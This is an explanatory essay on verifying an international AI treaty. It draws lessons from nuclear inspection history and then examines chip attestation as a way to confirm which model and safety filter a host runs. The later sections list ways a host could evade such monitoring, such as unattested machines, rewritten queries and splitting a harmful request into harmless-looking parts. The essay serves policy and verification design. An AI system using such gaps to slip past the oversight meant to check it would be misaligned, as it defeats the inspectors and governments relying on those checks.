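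Neither treaty is still in force. Russia stopped carrying out New START's verification measures in 2023, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. However, neither side can now send inspectors to check.

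The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November and reached only modest agreements, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three countries now plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). For any AI treaty between them, they would have to develop inspection habits almost from nothing.

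### What an information barrier lets through

None of these treaties gave inspectors a detailed radiation measurement of a warhead. Such a measurement could reveal the warhead's design, so specialists expected the host to supply the equipment and to hide the readings behind an information barrier, which is equipment and procedures that release only the information both sides have agreed to share.

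The United States and Russia worked on such an instrument for a storehouse at Mayak, in the Urals. As Kouzes and Fuller explain, the US Department of Defense was building the storehouse to hold up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons. The United States wanted confidence that the plutonium came from weapons, but Russia treated its isotopic composition, the proportions of its different forms, as secret.

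In their generic design, a closed container sits beside a set of detectors. One measures gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes are present and in what proportions. Others count neutrons, which helps establish the mass. A computer inside the barrier compares the results with agreed limits. For example, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 has to be low, because plutonium made for weapons contains little plutonium-240. The inspector sees a green light if the item passes and a red one if it fails.

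American inspectors could watch the measurement but could not see the data or touch the equipment. If anyone opened the system while a secret item was inside, a "security watchdog" would shut it down and erase everything. The barrier also blocks outside signals, which makes it harder for the host to operate a hidden switch remotely.

A green light alone proves almost nothing, though, because the host could connect it to a timer. The inspector has to gain confidence in everything between the detector and the lamp without watching it measure the secret item. Kouzes and Fuller propose giving the system two modes. In open mode, it measures harmless radioactive sources and shows the inspector all the details. In secure mode, it measures the secret item and shows only the light. Testing in open mode helps expose faults and clumsy fakes, but a well-made hidden switch would operate only in secure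 mode.

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes this kind of system, which measures physical attributes, from one that uses a template. A template system compares an item's radiation with that of a reference item and reports whether the two are similar. It needs less physics and can set a stricter test, but the inspector needs some reason to believe that the reference item is a real warhead, because if the host supplied a dummy instead, every matching dummy would pass.

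Enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. An inspector who could choose a new limit after each measurement could halve the range of possible values every time, and after ten answers the range would be 1/1,024 of its original size. The parties therefore have to fix the limits beforehand. The delay before the light comes on can also reveal information. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that a short counting time suggests a stronger source. A host can prevent this by making every measurement take the same time.

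The United States demonstrated a system of this kind at Los Alamos in August 2000. The Mayak storehouse was ready in 2003, but the two governments never agreed on how to monitor it, so the system was never used there. The project is good evidence that engineers can build an information barrier, but it offers little evidence that a suspicious government would trust its readings.

A barrier for AI might report only whether a training run had stayed below an agreed size. But it would have to report far more often than a warhead detector. Hourly reports would total 8,760 a year, so Daley's concern about a series of harmless-looking summaries would apply.

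### Ten copies and a random choice

MacArthur and colleagues summarize the remaining dispute on a slide as "Who gets it last?" Their procedure lets the host be the last to examine every copy of the instrument in private, but the inspector then chooses among the copies.

Both sides first design the instrument together, and each keeps a reference copy. The host then examines and certifies several identical units in private. The inspector picks one at random for use and one or more others to take home, and both sides seal the rest in a store as spares. The inspector can take its units apart in its own laboratory and compare them with the agreed design. Finally, the two sides test the chosen unit together in the host's building and use it for the inspection.

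The host can be confident that the unit in use is safe because it has certified all of them. The inspector never examines that unit alone, but it has grounds to trust it because the host had to decide whether to tamper before knowing which units the inspector would dismantle. This works only if both sides keep track of every unit, since otherwise the host could swap the chosen unit after the draw. Tolk adds that the inspector must take its sample before the system measures anything secret. Laboratory examination often destroys the sample, so the parties need to build more units than they will use.

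Suppose there are ten units, and the host has altered two. The inspector uses one and examines three, and its laboratory always recognises an alteration. The host succeeds if the unit in use is an altered one and the other altered unit is not among the three:

2/10 × 6/9 ≈ 13.3 per cent

The inspector discovers the cheating if at least one altered unit is among the three it examines:

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53.3 per cent

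In the remaining third of cases, the inspector uses a sound unit and finds nothing wrong, but both altered units are among the six spares. If that unit later breaks down, a spare chosen at random has a one-in-three chance of being altered. Inspectors therefore need to examine more spares whenever they take one out of the store.

Altering two units gives the host its best chance of success. Altering three lowers that chance to 12.5 per cent and raises the chance of discovery to about 71 per cent. A more cautious host would alter only one, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time and is discovered 30 per cent of the time. Even so, cheating would benefit the host on average only if the gain from a successful deception were more than three times the loss from exposure. Examining six units instead of three would reduce the host's best chance only to 10 per cent, because a single altered unit has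 a one-in-ten chance of being the one in use. The parties can reduce that chance further only by building more units.

These are good odds for the inspector, but they depend on two assumptions, that the laboratory is perfect and that some units are sound. Now suppose that all ten units share a flaw, perhaps in the processor, and that an examination finds it only one time in ten. If the three examinations are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

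0.9³ = 72.9 per cent

The unit in use is certain to have the flaw, so the host's chance of success is more than five times as high as before. An inspector who examined all nine other units would still miss the flaw 38.7 per cent of the time, and would need 29 examinations to bring that below 5 per cent. These figures also assume that the examinations are independent, which is optimistic. The same technicians using the same microscope will probably overlook the same thing every time, and if their method can't detect the flaw at all, more examinations won't help.

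Random selection therefore can't replace the ability to inspect. Opening a random sample reveals very little about the other units unless the inspector can recognise a bad one. A host that understood this would try to put a flaw in the common design, the software tools or a batch of chips rather than in individual units.

Tolk's defence against this is the "blind buy", an anonymous purchase that gives an adversary no chance to alter the goods for a particular customer. The purchase should include the compilers that turn the instrument's source code into a working program, since a corrupt compiler can add a hidden switch to clean code. Tolk also suggests buying enough processors for the whole inspection regime, from a single batch where practical. That makes the units easier to compare, but one bad batch would affect all of them. Blind buying works well for common parts sold by the million,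 but it would be much harder for the most advanced AI chips, which come from a few makers that know their large customers well.

### Why treaty engineers like old electronics

If inspection is the limiting factor, it makes sense to build an instrument that is easy to inspect. The processor is usually the hardest part to inspect. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a presentation from Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compares a custom chip, a chip that engineers configure after manufacture, and an ordinary general-purpose processor. The ordinary processor is the cheapest, but it has the most unneeded functions for an examiner to rule out.

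Kouzes and colleagues would disable unused hardware, do without an operating system if possible, and choose components partly for the quality of their documentation. MacArthur and colleagues want documents complete enough for an independent party to build a copy, and even suggest putting windows in the cabinets. Some of these choices make the instrument slower or slightly less precise, but its measurements are more useful because both sides can believe them, not just the maker.

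In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton described an extreme version of this idea, an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, compared with around 200 billion in a leading AI chip, and they are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Its designers could not have planned to deceive a warhead inspector decades later. A cheat could still put a modern chip inside an old-looking package, so inspectors would have to open some samples, but they would know what they should find.

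Publishing the design has a similar purpose. Both sides have to understand it anyway, so publication reveals little to either of them, and outside experts may find flaws that both teams missed. Publication would also help outsiders attack the instrument, but that is a smaller concern for the inspector, because the most dangerous attacker is the host, which already has the design.

Old electronics are much less practical in a data centre. A radiation detector can take several minutes to measure a single object, while one fast network cable may carry 400 billion bits a second. A 6502 running at a million cycles a second would have one cycle for every 400,000 bits. It could count alarms or control a lock, but it could not inspect the traffic. The parts that handle the traffic have to be fast, which makes them complicated. Some recent proposals for AI try to avoid requiring both sides to trust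 the same chip.

### What decades of work left unsolved

MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that much of their procedure was untried. A US-Russian project had explored parts of joint design but had not been a true joint development. Specialists often recommended random selection, but its practicalities were "not well understood", and the custody arrangements could become cumbersome and expensive.

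Joint testing was harder still. The obvious test is to have the instrument measure an object whose properties only the inspector knows. For a warhead detector, that object would contain kilograms of the host's plutonium and would be measured in the host's building, so it is hard to see how the inspector could use one without the host knowing which object it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the detectors' signals and test the rest of the system, but not the detectors themselves. MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the tests that could be allowed. AI inspectors can test their instruments more easily because they can invent test computations with little effort and keep the expected answers secret.

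Some later work tried to replace the single light with a record that the host could read first. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes the Red Box, a device that confirms that data come from genuine sensors, signs them and passes them to the host. The host can black out sensitive parts before forwarding the data, and the inspector can still tell that what remains is authentic. This suits a host that doesn't trust a barrier to keep its secrets. But the host could also black out evidence against it, so the parties would need strict rules about what it can remove.

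Thirty years after Simmons's paper, Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, described the need for both authentication and certification as a continuing challenge, which becomes harder when the equipment contains programmable devices. They proposed dividing an instrument into modules, so that one side could supply a part it especially cared about and the other side could still trust it. They thought this might be a major breakthrough, which suggests they considered the field far from an accepted solution.

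A year later Brotz was still recommending research into the more basic problem of how to confirm that a finished circuit board matches its approved design. Testers could measure how well a comparison method works by using it on some deliberately altered boards and counting how many it detects. That would replace the guess of one in ten in the example above with a measured figure, at least for the kinds of alteration the testers think of.

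Better methods would still not produce certainty. Kouzes and colleagues expect each gain in the inspector's confidence to cost more than the last, without confidence ever reaching 100 per cent. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Kouzes and Fuller tried to make that decision more orderly with a scale from zero, for equipment nobody has authenticated, to four, for the most authentication inspectors could reasonably afford. For treaty equipment they preferred level three, which includes independent tests and strong resistance to attack.

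MacArthur and colleagues also assumed that both governments were sincerely committed to the agreement, and they relied on reciprocity to discourage abuse. A host that makes unreasonable demands today can expect the same treatment when it sends its own inspectors abroad. Reciprocity is a stronger restraint when the two sides have similar things to protect, as they did for much of the Cold War, when the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. If one country's AI models were well ahead of its rival's, it would have more secrets to lose from a leaking instrument, and its rival would have more to gain from building one.

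## Does a neutral owner solve the problem?

Reciprocal inspection becomes harder to organise when more than two states take part. If 20 states inspected one another directly, they would form 190 pairs, each with its own disputes over equipment. A single inspectorate would need only 20 sets of arrangements and could hold every host to the same standard. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) adds that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The host also benefits, because it can admit an international agency's instrument instead of one from its rival's weapons laboratory.

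These advantages depend on the body being neutral in practice. It may legally own a camera that one government designed, another government's technicians maintain, and the host can unplug.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements, and two teams analysed it during a short research event in April 2026. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues took 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015 and sorted them by who does the inspecting.

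| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms | Mechanisms with challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 | 4 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 13 |

In two-party agreements, the parties inspect each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In larger agreements, they do so under 53 per cent, while a body created by the treaty is responsible for 26 per cent and an existing outside body for 21 per cent.

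Institutions are responsible for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but for nine of the 13 that allow challenge inspections, which a party demands because it suspects cheating. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. They also found that institutions tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examine particular items more closely. An AI monitor would need that closer access, which institutions have less experience with.

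These figures describe what treaties allow, not how well inspections worked. An inspection right counts the same whether or not anyone has used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets any member demand a challenge inspection, but none did so in its first 25 years. The database also leaves out agreements that failed because the parties could not agree on inspectors. Many of the 61 bilateral mechanisms come from treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they represent far fewer than 61 independent choices.

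The two teams made different recommendations from the same data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who count 33 treaties instead of 31, argue that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate of its own.

### When a host's stations go silent

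The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide monitoring network with 337 planned facilities. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects the readings and shares them with every country that has signed the treaty. But the host countries operate the stations, according to The Fiji Times. The treaty is also not yet in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

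On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site on Russia's White Sea coast killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Outside analysts soon concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia has seven of the stations in the CTBTO network that sample the air for radioactive particles, and two days after the explosion some of them stopped transmitting. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that only two were sending data by 13 August and two more had resumed by 20 August. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues".

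The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting first. Zalesovo and Bilibino stopped on 13 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019). A simulation showed the radioactive plume reaching Zalesovo that day, but Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the area on the simulation's map.

Many outsiders thought Russia had silenced the stations deliberately. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, cites a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely. If each of the seven stations independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given week, the chance that at least five would fail in the same week would be about six in a million. This rules out only separate faults. A fault in a shared communications link or an order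 from Moscow could silence all the stations at once.

Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or hide the design of the engine. Russia's weather service later named four radioactive isotopes it had detected, which confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else about the engine. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called the data transmissions "strictly voluntary" and said the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. His remarks made the technical explanation less convincing but did not disprove it.

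The test ban can tolerate such gaps fairly well because a nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that stations in other countries can detect. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites may show a data centre and its power lines, but they can't show what its chips are computing. If the host operated the only monitor in the building and its signal stopped, a neutral organisation would have no other monitor to check.

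### The relay stations in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to oversee Iraq's disarmament, had more control over its instruments but depended on a few governments for equipment and technicians. Its remote cameras and sensors eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first they recorded onto tapes, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

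Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained those relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas intercepted ordinary Iraqi military messages, which had little to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM had not authorised this and, according to Gellman, did not know about it. Gellman relied on government documents and US government employees who spoke anonymously. The employees said officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery was unlikely and the stakes were high enough to justify it.

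Other details in the account fit this story. UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American U-2 spy planes flew overhead. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's chief engineer over how little the engineer disclosed. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

A week before the report appeared, a State Department spokesman had dismissed the spying charges as material for Iraqi propaganda. After it appeared, American officials would neither confirm nor deny them. Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM's chairman Richard Butler and its former chairman Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation. Ekeus doubted that it had happened, saying that the relays stood in the open under Iraqi control and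 that Iraqi counter-intelligence officers kept taking them apart.

The host's own examinations protected it if Ekeus was right. But if Gellman's sources were right, a hostile security service repeatedly examined simple radio equipment and still missed an extra antenna. That would be discouraging for an AI host that had to look for a hidden channel inside a modern processor.

There is much less doubt about a separate operation, which the Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration said it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. Washington reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. News reports based on sources in Annan's office said the intercepted information had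 helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998.

UNSCOM had sought such help because it could not easily do the work alone. Time reports that an inspector, Scott Ritter, went to Israel to get radio scanners from its intelligence agency, Mossad. By early 1999 Iraq had shut the inspectors out, and a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly. This gave them a clearer duty to the UN, but the UN still had no laboratory of its own to design their equipment.

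### Whose money, staff and designs?

The IAEA is better protected from such infiltration than UNSCOM was, but it also depends on its members. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. More than 20 governments run support programmes that develop and test instruments, train inspectors or lend the agency specialists.

This does not put the IAEA under Washington's control. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and the agency decides for itself what to install. Haddal and colleagues also describe having one country's programme review an instrument developed by another's, so a dishonest designer would have to deceive a second government. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, but it would have trouble finding reviewers, because few countries have specialists who could examine an advanced chip thoroughly, and many of those countries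 are close allies of the United States.

### Two inspectorates with the same equipment

Some regions have their own inspectorate working alongside the IAEA. The 1957 Euratom treaty gives the European Commission legal powers over plant operators that the IAEA lacks. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel company under administration for four months after the company exported uranium without declaring it. Since 1992 Euratom and the IAEA have shared cameras, detectors and other equipment at many plants, under rules similar to those for joint use with an operator.

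Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel for rivals. Both built enrichment plants outside international inspection during the 1970s and 1980s, and each worried that the other might want a bomb. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, but on behalf of the joint agency. An Argentine and a Brazilian hold its two most senior posts and take turns in the top job.

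The IAEA also inspects these plants, under an agreement signed the same year, and shares equipment with ABACC. Other countries need the IAEA's separate conclusion because two neighbours that inspect only each other could agree to overlook each other's violations. An AI inspectorate run solely by the United States and China would have the same weakness. It might satisfy both governments but leave other countries unsure what the two had agreed to permit.

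ABACC did not end disputes over secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Later that year Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and equipment while the centrifuges stayed hidden. An AI host might accept a similar bargain, with instruments on the cables that enter and leave a group of chips but none inside the group.

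Argentina and Brazil, which founded ABACC, had some advantages that Washington and Beijing lack. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, their presidents had visited each other's sensitive plants, and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. ABACC made an improving relationship more durable, but it is weaker evidence that a joint body can create trust between governments whose relations are getting worse.

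### A new agency for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with institutions modelled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The new organisation would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the data looked suspicious or a member asked. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation.

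*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give the two leading AI powers more direct control. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some companies had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The draft also supports each power's own efforts to check the other, so neither would have to rely entirely on the technical body.

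The secretariat that Daley imagines would have a narrower job. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access if the records did not match. The two states would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This would leave less to the secretariat's political discretion, which may make the secretariat easier for rivals to accept.

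### National institutes and the Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to start with an existing institute. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the compact, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

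Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An expert who works in the building every day could learn far more than an occasional visitor, and might notice if somebody had moved an instrument. But the proposal leaves open who would choose these experts, own their instruments and receive their findings.

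Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham's first UN speech in September brought news of an AI defence partnership with the United States as well as the push for global rules. So China would have good reason to doubt a British inspector's neutrality. Stan also notes that President Trump rejects global rules of this kind, while Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing.

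A network of national institutes would depend less on any one country. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, launched such a network in November 2024 without China. If a Chinese institute joined, the network could send mixed teams, much as ABACC uses inspectors from both Brazil and Argentina. Otherwise, Beijing would see it as an inspectorate run by the United States and countries friendly to it.

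### Neutral countries and private firms

A third country could provide neutral ground for the equipment. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run agreed checks on private data, and a shared laboratory where they could test hardware together. This would largely avoid the dispute over who examines an instrument last, because neither side would be alone with it. But they warn that a party leaving an agreement might seize equipment on its own territory. Placing it in a third country reduces that risk, although the third country could then seize it or let somebody else in.

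Neutral countries have a mixed record in this role. The 1953 Korean armistice set up a commission of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officials, whose inspectors were to watch ports for forbidden weapons. Each side had chosen two of the four countries. The American-led command accused the North of evading the inspections and in 1956 made the inspection teams leave South Korea.

A supplier in a neutral country can still be compromised, as the Swiss company Crypto AG was. It sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, many of which found its Swiss base reassuring. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970, and that it had sold machines designed to let the two agencies read customers' messages. An AI inspectorate would still need to examine monitors bought from a neutral country.

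A private assurer could probably begin sooner than a treaty organisation and pay its staff better. But if the host paid its fees, the assurer would fear losing a client, like Gujarat's pollution auditors. It would also see only what the host agreed to show it, as today's AI evaluators do, unless the law required more. A private firm is also subject to its home country's laws. A rival state would worry about what an American court could order an American firm to disclose, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work.

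### Skill, secrecy and speed

Even an organisation that everyone accepted would have trouble recruiting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between 500,000 and 3 million. Hiring 100 engineers at the bottom of that range would cost 50 million dollars a year. That is small compared with the cost of a large data centre, but governments would have to exceed the usual international pay scales.

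The OPCW also limits most employees to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. In AI, inspectors on short terms might also avoid offending the companies they inspect because they expect to need a new job soon.

The secrecy problem is harder to solve with money. An inspectorate that visited every leading AI company would gradually gather information about all of them, making it a very attractive target for spies. It could reduce this danger by keeping only hashes and yes-or-no results. Daley suggests that a security-cleared or jointly trusted panel could handle sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and margins of uncertainty, but adds that this will not produce shared assurance unless the parties trust the panel with their information.

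The chemical inspectors' procedures date from 1997 and remain largely usable because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities, however, to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the test ban's monitoring system. For AI, Daley recommends short cycles of joint testing, which could begin unofficially before there is a treaty. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes drafting treaty frameworks in advance so governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. Preparing now would shorten the delay, but instruments approved in advance could still go out of date.

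### Great-power consent

A neutral body also needs powerful states to let it work. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The investigation blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the investigation's renewal, and it ended in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. An AI agency's voting rules could matter as much as its instruments.

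Automatic challenges would help with a related problem, which is that states have historically avoided formal challenges when the suspected violator has a great-power patron, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe. But an automatic system would need very few false alarms. If it checked 500 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one check in 1,000, it would trigger about 183 unnecessary inspections a year, or about one every two days. Governments would soon want somebody to review the alarms before sending inspectors, which would bring back some of the political discretion the system was supposed to remove.

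An automatic demand for access cannot force a great power to grant it. An executive council of the United States and China would at least involve both governments from the start, but either could probably block a finding against itself. A council that could overrule them would be more independent, but they would be less likely to join it.

The UN's scientific advisers acknowledge that it can be hard to find a third-party auditor everyone trusts. In that situation, they find it especially attractive to build verification into the AI hardware, so that less depends on the auditor.

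## Can the host's own chips serve as the instrument?

Many processors and AI chips can already sign statements about the software they are running. If inspectors could rely on those statements, they might not need to bring a device into the building, and nobody would have to settle which side examined it last. In this technology, called confidential computing, a program runs in a shielded part of the chip, where the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. Cloud companies adopted it to reassure customers who do not want the company to read their data. An inspector would instead use it to learn what software the host is running.

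### From a secret key to a signed report

Using the host's chips as the instrument depends on a secret that the vendor puts into each chip at manufacture. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each AI chip's fuses, which are tiny circuits that nobody can rewrite. The key that signs the chip's reports is derived from this kind of identity. The design should stop anyone, including the machine's owner, from reading the key in the fuses.

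When a machine starts up, it measures each piece of software before running it, which means computing the software's hash. It adds each hash to a running total in a protected register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next program))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. If the host replaces one program, or loads the same programs in a different order, the final value changes. Nobody knows a practical way to choose other programs that would produce the expected value.

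The approved program then runs behind the shield, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the program's memory with keys that the host's operating system does not have. On request, the processor produces a signed report, or attestation, that contains the measurements, the chip's firmware version and a small field for data from the program. The inspector checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends in the vendor's root key. Intel and AMD each run an online service that supplies the certificates for individual chips.

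AMD's design also ties the signing key to the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how it works. Slightly simplified, the chip takes a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, using fewer rounds for newer firmware:

key for version v = the root secret hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 10 gets a value that the chip has hashed 245 times. Hashing it once more gives the value for version 9, but nobody can run a hash backwards to get the value for version 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore can't sign as if the machine were up to date, as long as the root secret stays safe.

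AI chips need a processor of this kind beside them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a machine in which an Intel processor and Nvidia's chips each provide a report, and the Nvidia chips release the session keys only after both pass. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 encrypted its traffic with the processor but left its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unprotected. The later Blackwell chips protect both.

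Until recently, AI companies could object that shielding slowed their machines too much. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without shielding on one machine with eight Blackwell chips. With shielding, answering queries was only 1 to 3 per cent slower with the right settings, but 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. They assumed the shielding was secure, and they did not measure traffic between machines, which matters a great deal when training uses thousands of them.

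Shielding also deprives inspectors of a possible second source of evidence. Nvidia switches off detailed performance tracing in this mode because a trace could leak secrets.

### Who controls each link?

An attestation is useful only if every link in this chain holds, and different parties control different links.

| Link | Who controls it | How that party could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key in the chip | The vendor and its factory | Keep a copy |
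| Certificates and revocation lists | The vendor | Certify a key that is not in any chip, or leave a stolen key on the approved list |
| Firmware | The vendor writes and signs it; the host installs it | The vendor could add a hidden switch; the host could keep an old, flawed version |
| Approved program | Whoever writes it and whoever reviews it | Include a flaw that passes every later check |
| Start-up and network | The host | Load other software (which changes the measurement) or send work elsewhere (which does not) |
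| Building and machine | The host | Tamper with the hardware |

Attestation moves the inspector's trust from the host to the chip vendor. The inspector relies on Intel, AMD or Nvidia to guard its root keys, certify only real chips and design hardware protections that work, rather than on the host's statement about its software. This is a good exchange when the vendor has no interest in the result. The inspector gains much less when the host makes its own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

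Shen and Qin also mention that AMD lets cloud companies use customised signing keys. An inspector would need to know which kind of key signed a report, and would have reason to refuse a customised key if the cloud company were the host.

### Proving which model answered

Suppose a host claims that Model A answers its customers' questions, with Filter 3 in front of it to block dangerous requests. The inspector wants proof for one question. The two sides first agree on a small program that loads the model and the filter, checks the hash of each, passes the question through both and signs the answer. The inspector builds this program from its source code and notes the measurement that a genuine chip should report. It already has the hash of Model A from the day of the safety tests. The check then runs as follows:

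1. The inspector sends the host a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The shielded program creates fresh keys. It puts a hash of the public ones, combined with the random number, into the spare space in the chip's report.
3. The processor and the AI chip sign their reports. The inspector checks both signatures, the vendors' revocation lists and the measurement. The random number shows that the reports are new.
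4. The inspector encrypts the question so that only the shielded program can read it.
5. The program returns the answer with a signature that covers all the parts:

H(model) ‖ H(filter) ‖ H(question) ‖ H(answer) ‖ random number

If everything matches, the inspector has strong evidence that Model A and Filter 3 produced this answer to this question. The host never has to show the inspector the model's weights. The evidence depends on the vendors being honest and on the shield being intact.

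### What a valid signature leaves out

The signature covers one answer from one machine. The host might have 1,000 machines and run a different model on the other 999. Sending more questions helps only if the host cannot recognise them as the inspector's and send them all to the first machine. An attestation also cannot verify a negative claim, such as "we are not training anything new", because the host would not request a report from the machines that were training. The inspector needs a complete list of the host's chips from some other source.

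The inspector encrypted its own question, but most customers type theirs into the host's website. The host can rewrite those questions before they reach the shielded program and rewrite the answers on their way out. A user planning a cyberattack could also split the job into 20 innocent-looking questions, each of which would pass the approved filter and receive a valid signature.

Approved code can have flaws that its hash does not reveal. If Filter 3 fails to recognise dangerous requests in Welsh, its hash will still match the approved version's. A start-up measurement also does not reveal whether an attacker later took control of the running program. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that Intel's design has registers for recording software loaded after start-up, while AMD's currently has no comparable feature.

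### A trial with a real model

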